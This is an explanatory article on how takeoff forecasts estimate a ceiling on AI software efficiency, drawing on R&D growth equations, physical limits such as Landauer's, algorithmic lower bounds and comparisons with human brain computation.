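# Upper bounds on AI software efficiency and their dependence on deep learning

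## What is a ceiling on AI software efficiency, and why do takeoff models need one?

A ceiling on AI software efficiency is the limit on how efficient AI software can become on fixed hardware. It matters mainly to takeoff models, which forecast how quickly AI would go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. Several of these models centre on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over improving AI software, the better software makes them better researchers, and progress accelerates without any additional chips. Under some assumptions, the equations then yield infinite progress within a year. No computer can do an infinite amount of useful work, so the modeller has to decide where the improvement stops.

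The best-known estimate of this ceiling comes from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research group Forethought. They call the ceiling the "effective limits" of software and acknowledge that their figure for it involves a fair amount of guesswork. The existence of some ceiling is much less controversial. They give the example of a basic calculator, which no program could make perform as well as a top human expert.

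### Software and effective compute

In this literature, "software" covers everything that improves AI other than more or better hardware. It includes the design of a neural network, the training procedure, the data, later fine-tuning, the techniques a model uses while it answers, and the scaffolding, which is the surrounding program that lets a model use tools or work with other models. The move from LSTMs, an older kind of network used for text, to the Transformer, which today's language models are based on, was a software improvement. So was the arrival of models that reason at length before they reply.

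Researchers count computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a floating-point operation such as a multiplication. They express large gaps in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. To put software on the same scale, they use effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the software's efficiency relative to a baseline year. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a takeoff model in 2023 with an example in which one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software. A 2025 training run of 10^25 FLOP would then count as 10^26 effective FLOP relative to 2020.

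In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates the effect of a tenfold gain in effective compute for AI that already matches top human professionals. A developer could run three times as many copies of the AI, each 1.25 times as fast and 20 times higher in the ranking of human professionals, such as moving from the 1,000th best person in a field to the 50th. Greenblatt calls this estimate speculative, and a developer could use the same gain in other ways.

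Training efficiency is also distinct from runtime efficiency. Training efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training computation. If last year's methods needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some test score and this year's need 10^24, training efficiency has risen tenfold. Runtime efficiency is how much output the finished model produces with a given amount of computation. If a data centre that could run 1,000 copies of a model can now run 2,000 copies of an equally good one, runtime efficiency has doubled.

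A developer can use a gain in training efficiency to get the same capability from less computation (a downward gain) or more capability from the same computation (an upward gain). For example, if software becomes a hundred times more efficient, a developer who trained a system with 10^26 FLOP could train an equally capable one with 10^24 FLOP, or use 10^26 FLOP again and get a system that would have needed 10^28 FLOP with the old software. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), OpenAI's step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly gave the same performance at lower cost, while the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 increased capability.

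The simplest picture, in which a software improvement delivers both gains equally and one number describes it, sometimes fails. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it imitated and needed 3% of the training computation. That is a downward gain of more than thirtyfold, but distillation can't help a developer surpass the best existing model, because it needs a better model to imitate.

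Downward gains probably also run out sooner. Davidson and Houlden point out that nobody could train a system with general human abilities using only the computation of one GPT-4 forward pass, whereas it is far less clear how good a system trained with 10^28 FLOP might be. They therefore distinguish the two limits and state their ceiling as an upward one. Most measurements, however, are of downward gains. When a reader raised this in the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson replied that he knew of no data on upward gains.

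Takeoff models compress all of this into a single quantity, the level of software. For Davidson and Houlden, software has doubled when a developer can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same hardware, or when an improvement in speed or quality helps AI research as much as twice the copies would. They count one doubling of training efficiency as roughly two doublings of software, since it yields better models as well as cheaper ones. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion disliked combining so much into one number and wanted at least efficiency and quality measured separately. The complaint is fair, and Davidson and Houlden themselves call the conversion speculative. They accept it because the feedback loop they want to study depends on the total amount of research the AIs can do, so they need a way to measure that total.

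### The law of motion

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for how a technology improves, and takeoff modellers borrowed it. The version in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* goes back to the economist Charles Jones. In words, the growth rate of software equals a constant, times research effort to a power, times software to the power minus beta. With S for the level of software and E for research effort, it reads:

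(1/S) · dS/dt = θ · E^λ · S^(−β)

The left side is the proportional growth rate, so a value of 0.1 per month means software improves by about 10% a month. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how progress changes with the number of researchers working at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. In practice, researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results, so Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder the next improvement becomes once researchers have found the easy ones. If β is 1, every doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate that a given effort can sustain.

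The ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to software R&D, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling cumulative effort doubles software efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. The equation also implies that if research effort grows at a steady rate for long enough, software efficiency ends up growing r times as fast.

Researchers can estimate r from historical data, though not well. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers log the tests they run on each proposed change. Epoch AI used these logs to estimate an r of about 0.83 (standard error 0.15). For training efficiency in computer vision, the median estimate was 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Three other areas of software also had medians above 1, but for every area except chess the researchers had only one data point for output, an average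 growth rate over some years. For the United States economy as a whole, r seems to be near 0.3. Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision figure, adjust it up and down for several factors, and reach a median of 1.2 with bounds of 0.4 and 3.6. The evidence for values above 1 is suggestive but relies on weak data and misspecified models, according to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

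### How software becomes infinite

In the equation so far, effort comes from outside, from human researchers whose number grows at its own pace. Now let AI do all the research. Forethought's name for AI that can do this is ASARA, short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation. Effort then equals the computation c on which the AI researchers run, times the efficiency of their software, so E = cS. Substituting this into the law of motion gives:

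(1/S) · dS/dt = θ · c^λ · S^(λ − β)

Hardware is fixed, so everything on the right except S is constant. If r is below 1, λ is smaller than β and the growth rate falls as software improves, because problems get harder faster than the researchers get better. If r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially at a constant rate. If r is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate, which brings the next improvement sooner. Software then grows faster than any exponential and reaches infinity after a time of 1/((λ − β) · g), where g is the growth rate at the start.

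Forethought illustrates the mechanism with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last (2, then 3, then 4.5), the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, each three quarters as long as the one before. If that pattern continued, the intervals would add up to only eight months, even with infinitely many doublings. The slowing case corresponds to an r of about 0.6 and the accelerating case to about 1.7.

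Software efficiency can become infinite in the model without extreme inputs. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and, in their median case, that ASARA makes progress eight times faster when it arrives. With their median r of 1.2 and their median allowance for waste in parallel work, each doubling takes only about 3.4% less time than the last, which an observer would barely notice at first. Yet if nothing else changed, software efficiency would improve a millionfold in roughly five and a half months and become infinite in roughly eleven.

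Some models of whole economies also predict infinite output in finite time, which Trammell and Korinek note in *Economic growth under transformative AI* is ruled out by basic physics. They take such models to describe a path that growth might follow for a while, until land, energy or some other factor becomes scarce. A simulation of AI software has to include such a limit explicitly. Otherwise, software efficiency becomes infinite in finite time in every run with r above 1, and the simulation can't give a finite estimate of how much progress fits into a year. Davidson and Houlden therefore add a ceiling and let r decline to zero as software approaches it. When r starts below 1, the ceiling matters much less, because progress slows down by itself and may never come near it.

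### Three meanings of "limit"

A claim that AI software has a limit can mean three things. One is the software ceiling proper, the best that any program could do on given hardware. This ceiling exists because a computer with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so for any fixed task and scoring method, at least one program scores as high as any other. The ceiling exists even if nobody ever finds that program.

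A paradigm is a family of methods that share a basic recipe, and a paradigm limit is the best that family could do. Today's paradigm, deep learning, adjusts a large neural network by gradient descent, which changes the network's numerical settings in small steps to reduce its errors on a large dataset. Better network designs and cleaner data are improvements within the paradigm. Once researchers had exhausted such improvements, deep learning would be at its limit, but a quite different sort of program might still do far better on the same machine.

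A stall point is the level at which progress stops even though better programs exist, because the researchers, human or artificial, lack the data, experiments or ideas to find them. A lack of experiments is the clearest case. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI said that many software innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale, and some techniques that matter a great deal for large models would plausibly have been a waste of time on small ones. With hardware fixed, a developer could have a million AI researchers waiting for the same few large test runs. Epoch AI warns that the equation above overstates the case for an explosion if experiments use a lot of computation that better software does not save.

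Data could also run short. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that much recent progress came from using up existing text, mainly the internet and books, and could not see how AI researchers would find more of it. Davidson agreed that the neglect of data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses, but added that internet text is poorly suited to teaching real-world tasks and that abundant AI labour might produce something better. A data shortage would limit what researchers can reach without changing how good the best possible program is.

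A new paradigm can get past a paradigm limit by replacing the methods the limit applies to. It can also move a stall point, for instance if its methods learn from less data or need fewer large experiments. It cannot raise the software ceiling, which already covers every possible program, including those of paradigms nobody has thought of. If a forecaster puts the ceiling at a million times the efficiency of today's software, and a new method then reaches ten million times on the same hardware, the forecaster's estimate was too low and the ceiling itself has not moved.

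A bound is paradigm-neutral if it holds for every possible method. For example, a machine that performs at most 10^15 FLOP per second cannot perform 10^16 FLOP in one second, whatever program it runs. By contrast, under the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a language model makes the best use of its training computation with about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per adjustable parameter. Researchers fitted this law to the performance of one kind of neural network, so it is not guaranteed to hold for any other kind of learner.

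The unit used to measure software efficiency can also tie an estimate of the ceiling to a paradigm. Effective compute measures new software by the amount of computation that older software would need for the same result. For example, a new method might match today's methods at 10^24 FLOP but gain as much from each tenfold increase in computation as they gain from a thousandfold increase. It would have no advantage at 10^24 FLOP and a ten-thousandfold advantage at 10^26. If today's methods could not reach some result with any amount of computation, the gain would have no finite value. Expressing a ceiling as a number of orders of magnitude above present software therefore assumes that new and old methods are similar enough to compare on one scale.

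Forethought counts ideas for new paradigms as part of software, so in principle its ceiling should allow for them. However, Davidson and Houlden's simulation leaves out the possibility that superhuman AI finds a radically new paradigm, and they say that they therefore underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Open Philanthropy's framework explicitly describes developers reaching human-level AI by improving and scaling up methods within the current paradigm. The published ceilings may therefore partly reflect the limits of deep learning rather than those of AI software in general.

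One critic in the LessWrong discussion thought that known physical limits barely constrain the estimate, and asked why Davidson and Houlden allow a factor of 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements on the brain's way of learning rather than, say, three million. Davidson agreed that this factor was especially ungrounded and that a much wider range would be reasonable. But he thought a higher ceiling might change the forecasts less than the critic supposed, because r has a good chance of falling below 1 over ten orders of magnitude of progress, and software progress would then slow well before reaching any ceiling.

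## What do physics and computer science rule out?

Physics limits how many operations a computer can perform with a given amount of energy. For certain tasks, computer scientists have proved the minimum number of operations any program needs. A similar proof for AI research would put a ceiling on AI software efficiency, but nobody has produced one, and the existing limits help little in estimating the minimum for AI research.

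### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer cannot erase a bit of information without releasing some heat. Erasure sets a bit that could be 0 or 1 to one fixed value. This lowers the machine's entropy, so the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. That requires releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

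Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds this to 3 × 10^20 and converts it into a limit on FLOP. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes two as input and outputs one, so it erases at least 8 bits. With a few more for intermediate steps, each operation erases about 10 bits, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Forethought estimates that chips in 2025 managed about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so the limit was about 3 million times higher (6.5 OOMs).

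Ten erasures is a generous assumption. In an ordinary chip nearly every logic gate discards information, and a simple 8-bit multiplier has about 300 gates. If each gate lost one bit, the gap would shrink to about five OOMs. Colder chips would not help a data centre as a whole, because even an ideal refrigerator uses as much energy as the lower temperature saves.

### Current chips and reversible computing

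Today's processors use CMOS technology and lose energy mainly by switching transistors and charging the wires between them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how far engineers could reduce both losses. It puts the least energy per transistor switch at between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, roughly ten to a few hundred times the Landauer minimum, because a transistor working close to that minimum would make too many random errors. A compact circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time, so the paper uses a minimum of 30 switches per operation. It allows up to 3,000 to account for control circuits and other overhead.

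They then drew many random combinations of plausible values for these quantities and for the length, capacitance and voltage of the wires. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. To compare this with Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, they assumed that the energy an operation uses rises with the square of the number of bits. Under that assumption, current technology could improve on the H100's efficiency by a factor of about 207, or 2.3 OOMs. Getting closer to the Landauer limit would require a different kind of chip. Ho and colleagues deliberately left out analog computing, optical connections, carbon nanotubes and designs that compute inside the memory.

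They also left out reversible computing, which could in principle avoid the Landauer limit. The limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough extra output to reconstruct its inputs. A computer built from such gates could calculate an answer, copy it, and then run the calculation backwards to return its working memory to its initial state without erasing any information.

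To benefit, engineers would also need adiabatic circuits, which move electric charge gradually and recover most of the energy instead of turning it into heat. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), classical physics sets no known fundamental limit on how little energy such computations could use. The same paper cites a 2012 processor, Piledriver, whose clock circuit worked on roughly this principle and cut total energy use by 24%, but Ho and colleagues expect that a fully reversible processor would need a substantial redesign. Gradual switching also makes each circuit slower, so a developer would need more chips to do the same work in the same time.

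### How much an operation can buy

These figures are all for operations per joule, but how much a computer can achieve with a given number of operations also depends on the algorithm. To sort a billion numbers, a simple program that compares every number with every other makes about 5 × 10^17 comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, makes fewer than 3 × 10^10. At a billion comparisons per second, the simple program takes about 16 years and merge sort takes about 29 seconds. That is a gain of seven OOMs on the same chip, with no change in its energy efficiency.

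The human brain also shows that energy efficiency is a poor guide to intelligence. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, a common estimate, and uses about 20 watts, it performs about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, only about five times Forethought's figure for a 2025 chip. This does not imply that a 2025 chip could run a program a fifth as capable as a person.

The Landauer limit applies to any AI paradigm, but it limits hardware. In a software intelligence explosion the chips stay the same, so their distance from the limit does not affect how far software can improve. Forethought estimates the room for improvement separately, at about 6 orders of magnitude for chip technology and about 12 for software, and bases the software estimate on a comparison with human learning instead of on thermodynamics.

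The software ceiling for a task is the number of operations that today's best program uses divided by the fewest that any program could use. Physics does not give that minimum.

### Finitely many programs

Hardware does limit software in a more basic way, because a given machine can run only finitely many programs. Eth and Davidson (2025) make this argument in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and add that software improvements can't take effect arbitrarily fast, because signals take time to travel through the hardware. Light in a vacuum travels about 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100's clock.

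The counting argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the upper bound is. A memory of 80 gigabytes holds 6.4 × 10^11 bits, so the number of its possible contents has more than 190 billion digits. The argument relies only on the number of programs being finite, so it would work equally well if the best program were twice as efficient as today's or 10^30 times as efficient. Finding out how efficient the best program is would require testing every program, which is impossible, or proving a result that covers all of them.

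The best program may also be one that no research process would ever find. Some possible contents of the memory already include the design of a much better AI, or the answers to every question on a particular exam. Such a program needs almost no computation, but a researcher could write it only by already knowing what it contains. The maximum that the counting argument guarantees could therefore be far above anything human or AI researchers could reach.

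Eth and Davidson acknowledge "tremendous uncertainty" about how far the limit lies above the first AI systems that can fully automate AI research. They see no good reason to expect the limit to be only slightly above those systems. Humans are presumably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, people differ widely in ability, and societies keep gaining from larger populations and more specialisation. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that progress stops near the human level, but they leave open whether the remaining room is two orders of magnitude or twenty. Eth and Davidson also say that other limits might stop progress much earlier.

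### Proven floors for single problems

When a problem is exactly defined, computer scientists can sometimes prove a lower bound, a minimum number of steps that any algorithm needs. The easiest lower bounds come from the need to read the input. In November 2026 an international team found a way to colour any flat map with four colours, so that no neighbouring regions match, in time proportional to the size of the map. No method can do fundamentally better, because a computer must examine each region at least once (Daily Baltic, *Researchers find fastest way to color any planar map*, 2026). But this kind of bound only limits how slowly the number of steps can grow with the size of the input. A program that takes ten steps per region and one that takes ten million both run in time proportional to the size of the map, although they differ by six OOMs.

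Comparison sorting has a more precise lower bound. A list of n items can be in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1), and each comparison between two items has two possible outcomes. After k comparisons a program can distinguish at most 2^k orders, so it needs at least log2(n!) comparisons in the worst case. Three items have six possible orders, and two comparisons can distinguish only four, so sorting them can take three. For a billion items the minimum is about 28.5 billion comparisons, and merge sort needs at most 28.9 billion, so no comparison sort can reduce the worst-case number by more than 2%.

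Even this bound applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. If the items are whole numbers of limited length, a program can put them into piles by their last digit, then by the next digit, and so on, without comparing any two of them. A lower bound covers every algorithm within a stated model of computation, but a program outside that model may beat it.

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless method can, on average, compress messages below the entropy of their source, which measures how unpredictable the messages are. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits per flip, so a record of a million flips needs about 470,000 bits on average. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, so the entropy of human text sets a minimum prediction error for every possible language model. Nobody knows the exact entropy of human text, and the theorem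 does not specify how much computation a model needs to get close to that minimum.

Learning requires a minimum amount of data. Suppose that one of a million possible rules is correct and that each example gives the learner one yes-or-no answer. Nineteen answers have only 524,288 possible combinations, so the learner needs at least 20 examples to be sure of identifying the correct rule. If prior knowledge eliminates all but a thousand rules, the minimum falls to ten. Random variation raises the minimum. For example, a tester needs about 27,000 independent questions to tell whether an AI system answers 50% or 51% of questions correctly, with a 5% chance of error either way. These minimums apply to any learner, but they limit how few examples it can use, not how few FLOP.

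### An algorithm that reached its floor

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total length, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. An algorithm has to look at every possible link, because any link it ignored might have been the shortest. If there are m links, the number of steps must therefore grow at least in proportion to m. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan matched this lower bound with an algorithm that makes random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle published an algorithm without randomness whose number of steps grows in proportion to m multiplied by the inverse Ackermann function, which stays below five for any network that could physically exist. According to *Minimum Spanning Tree*, an entry in an online catalogue of algorithmic problems, this was still the record for algorithms without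 randomness in August 2026.

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song closed the gap with *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and quotes the three researchers' statement that an AI model, 6.2 Astra, generated the main ideas.

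The result also established the running time of an algorithm that Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published in 2002. They had proved that the algorithm was optimal, but they did not know how long it took. It uses brute force to find the best procedure for very small networks, where there are few enough procedures to check them all, and then uses those procedures to solve the full problem. Since no algorithm can beat it by more than a constant factor, the new result implies that it runs in linear time.

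Researchers had known since 2000 that algorithms for this problem could improve by at most a factor of about five, apart from constant factors, but closing that gap took another 26 years. Finding the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others is now in a similar position. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) gives an algorithm whose number of steps is at most the size of the input times a triple logarithm, again apart from constant factors. For a billion points, the triple logarithm is about 2.3.

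### Large gaps and false floors

For many harder problems, the best known algorithms take vastly more steps than the proven minimum. One example is the permanent, a sum of products of the entries of a square matrix. The blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes Anthropic's November 2026 proof that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. For an n × n matrix, the proven minimum is 2 to a power that grows like (log n)^(4/3), whereas the best known methods take about 2^n steps. If the unknown constant in the exponent were 1, the minimum for a matrix with 1,000 rows would be about three million steps, only three times the number of entries. The best known methods would take about 2^1000 steps, a number with 302 digits.

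Other problems have no useful proven lower bound on the computation they need. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, or has proved that none exists. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this kind of search, and whether any of them can be solved efficiently is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

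Where proofs are missing, researchers often rely on conjectures, which can be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. It held that the running time must grow exponentially with n, and many lower bounds for other problems depended on it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly, and OpenAI refuted it as well. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Neither refutation lets anyone solve a practical problem faster.

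The lower bound most relevant to today's AI is on the cost of matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computation in a neural network. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^3 steps. Many researchers thought that the cost could come close to n^2, which is about the cost of writing down the entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint of 24 November 2026 in which OpenAI argues that the cost can come close to n^(9/4) but no lower. OpenAI released it with a partial machine-checked proof. If the full proof holds, then for matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, no method can be more than a thousand times faster than the schoolbook method. The bound would still cover only exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. Neural networks tolerate approximate results, and some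 other kind of learner might not multiply matrices at all.

### Why general competence has no known floor

To prove a lower bound, a mathematician needs an exact statement of the input and of what counts as a correct output. These exist for a task like sorting a list, but not for finding a better way to train AI systems, because the possible answers are open-ended and researchers may only recognise a good one after testing it.

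Most lower bounds concern the worst possible input, so a formal benchmark for AI research would not remove the difficulty. Real problems usually have structure that a program can exploit. Predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard in some simplified mathematical models, which puts it in the same class of difficult problems as the search for 300 mutual friends. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold nevertheless predicts the shapes of many natural proteins accurately, because it has learned regularities they share. A lower bound on one fixed problem also doesn't prevent an AI researcher from accepting an approximate answer, reusing earlier results, or switching to an easier problem whose solution is just as useful.

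Some parts of AI research have minimum requirements, but researchers can often get around them. A developer needs many thousands of test questions to detect a one-point gain in accuracy, as in the example above. The developer needs fewer if the old and new versions of the system answer the same questions, or if the test uses a more sensitive measure than right or wrong.

Reading the training data also sets a minimum on compute, though a very low one. Consider a training run that uses 10^26 FLOP on ten trillion tokens, or 10^13 FLOP per token. Any program that reads all of that text needs at least one operation per token, or 10^13 FLOP in total. This leaves room for 13 OOMs of improvement, one more than Forethought's estimate of 12, so the minimum doesn't rule out that estimate. A better learner might not need all the text, which would make the minimum even lower.

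Evidence from a working system is easier to obtain than a proof about all programs. If a system reaches a given level of ability with a known amount of computation, the best possible software is at least that efficient. The human brain is the usual example, although researchers disagree about how close it comes to the best possible design.

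## How is a ceiling estimated from the human brain?

A person can learn to do AI research in about thirty years, and Davidson and Houlden base their ceiling on an estimate of the computation that learning takes. They estimate that ASARA, the AI that fully automates AI research, would need 2 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more training computation than a human learner, and that the best possible software would need 4 to 10 OOMs less. Adding the two ranges puts the ceiling 6 to 16 OOMs above ASARA.

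Estimates of the distance from ASARA to the brain use quantities that scientists can partly measure, such as the number of connections between neurons, but estimates of the distance from the brain to the ceiling rely mostly on guesses.

### ASARA and a human lifetime

Davidson and Houlden assume that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second and that a person learns for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds. Multiplying the two gives 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime of learning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same figure and credits it to a 2021 estimate by Ajeya Cotra.

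Davidson and Houlden assume that ASARA is trained with 10^28 FLOP, about 500 times the estimated computation behind GPT-4 and a tenth of what they expected the largest AI company to manage by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* had estimated that the supply of chips would allow runs of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP by then. ASARA's training run would use 10,000 times the 10^24 FLOP estimated for human learning, so ASARA would learn 4 OOMs less efficiently than a person.

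Comparing an AI's training run with a human brain's learning is only fair if both are equally useful per unit of computation once trained. Davidson and Houlden assume that they are, so each FLOP does as much for AI research in ASARA as in an expert's brain. They chose this assumption to fit their definition of ASARA, in which 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace each researcher at a company. Suppose the company's computers perform 10^21 FLOP per second, enough to finish the training run in about four months. If matching one person takes 10^15 FLOP per second, the same computers could then do the work of a million people. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that is about 1,000 per researcher, close to the 900 (30 × 30) implied by the definition. The numbers are consistent, but nobody has measured whether a FLOP in a future AI will be as useful as one in a brain.

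People don't start learning from nothing, because the brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Counting that evolution as training would make human learning look far less efficient. But the software ceiling is about how well the best program performs, however much search it took to find, and ASARA's 10^28 FLOP also leaves out the decades of research behind its design. People also inherit little information compared with what they learn. Davidson and Houlden put the information in the human genome at no more than about 10^9 bits, while the brain has at least 10^14 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another, so genes can't specify the strength of each synapse.

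A better reason to doubt the 4 OOMs is that a human lifetime produces one specialist, whereas ASARA would have to cover the specialities of a whole company. Language models already have more general knowledge than any living person. If people needed a hundred lifetimes to learn as much, the human figure would rise to 10^26 FLOP and the gap would shrink to 2 OOMs. The right correction is probably smaller, since specialists share much of what they know, such as language and basic mathematics.

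### How much computation the brain needs

The figure of 10^15 FLOP per second comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how much computation would be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. The minimum could be lower. Carlsmith compares the task to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an existing one, which shows how many bricks are enough, though a better design might need far fewer.

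Carlsmith gives most weight to a method based on the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. A simple model needs about one FLOP to calculate how a signal affects the receiving neuron, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Calculating whether each neuron fires adds a similar amount, at 100 to a million FLOP per second per neuron. Carlsmith is significantly uncertain about the computation needed for learning, such as changes in the strength of synapses, but expects it to fall within the same range.

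The other methods give less precise answers:

- EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP per second. Carlsmith then assumes that this task occupies about 1% of the brain's visual cortex and that full human performance would take 100 times more computation. Scaled up to the whole brain, this gives 10^15 to 10^16. Carlsmith calls these assumptions "very made-up".
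- Neural networks that imitate the retina, scaled up in the same way, suggest 10^16 to 10^20.
- A computer running on the brain's 20 watts at the Landauer limit could perform about 10^21 FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers. This would be a firm upper bound only if the brain's operations resembled FLOP, and they may not.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. Neuroscientists have no consensus, and Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low figures.

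The shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) gives reasons for both higher and lower estimates. Some very detailed models of single neurons would imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a program may not need to imitate each one. Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower estimates stronger. A lower estimate would mean that human learning is more efficient relative to AI, leaving more room for software to improve.

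The table shows how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) more efficiently a person learns than an AI system trained to the same level, for different estimates of the brain's computation and different training runs. A negative number means that the AI system learns more efficiently.

| Brain (FLOP per second) | Lifetime learning (FLOP) | Gap for a 10^26 FLOP run | Gap for a 10^28 FLOP run | Gap for a 10^29 FLOP run |
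|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | −4 | −2 | −1 |

If training ASARA takes 10^28 FLOP, Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain gives a gap of 2 to 6 OOMs, the same range that Davidson and Houlden use. They intend their range to cover uncertainty about ASARA's training run as well, but uncertainty about the brain already accounts for all of it. Allowing a factor of ten either way for the training run would widen the range to 1 to 7 OOMs.

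The brain's assumed speed also affects how AI and people compare after training. If a brain needs only 10^13 FLOP per second, an ASARA that meets the definition above would use a hundred times more computation than a person to do the same work. Davidson and Houlden estimate only the room for improvement in training efficiency, so their total leaves out these 2 OOMs.

Memory limits are a reason to expect less room for software improvement. Carlsmith's estimates assume that a computer has enough memory, and can move data quickly enough, to use all of its FLOP. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths that his brain simulation required, so he had to regenerate the wiring at every time step. Even at one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses would fill 100 terabytes, the memory of about 1,250 Nvidia H100 chips, although a single H100 can perform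 roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. A very different program might reach human ability with far less memory, but a developer with fixed hardware could not simply copy the brain's approach. The brain is therefore weaker evidence about what those chips could do than the FLOP comparison suggests.

### The same method with other training runs

Forethought reached its March 2025 estimate of about 12 OOMs in the same way, but started from GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released. It assumed that training computation would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, about 11,000-fold, and rounded the result to 10^29 FLOP. The gap to the brain is then 5 OOMs. Forethought added Davidson and Houlden's range of 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements on the brain, which gives a total with a midpoint of 12. The midpoint of Davidson and Houlden's own total is 11, only because they assumed a smaller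 training run.

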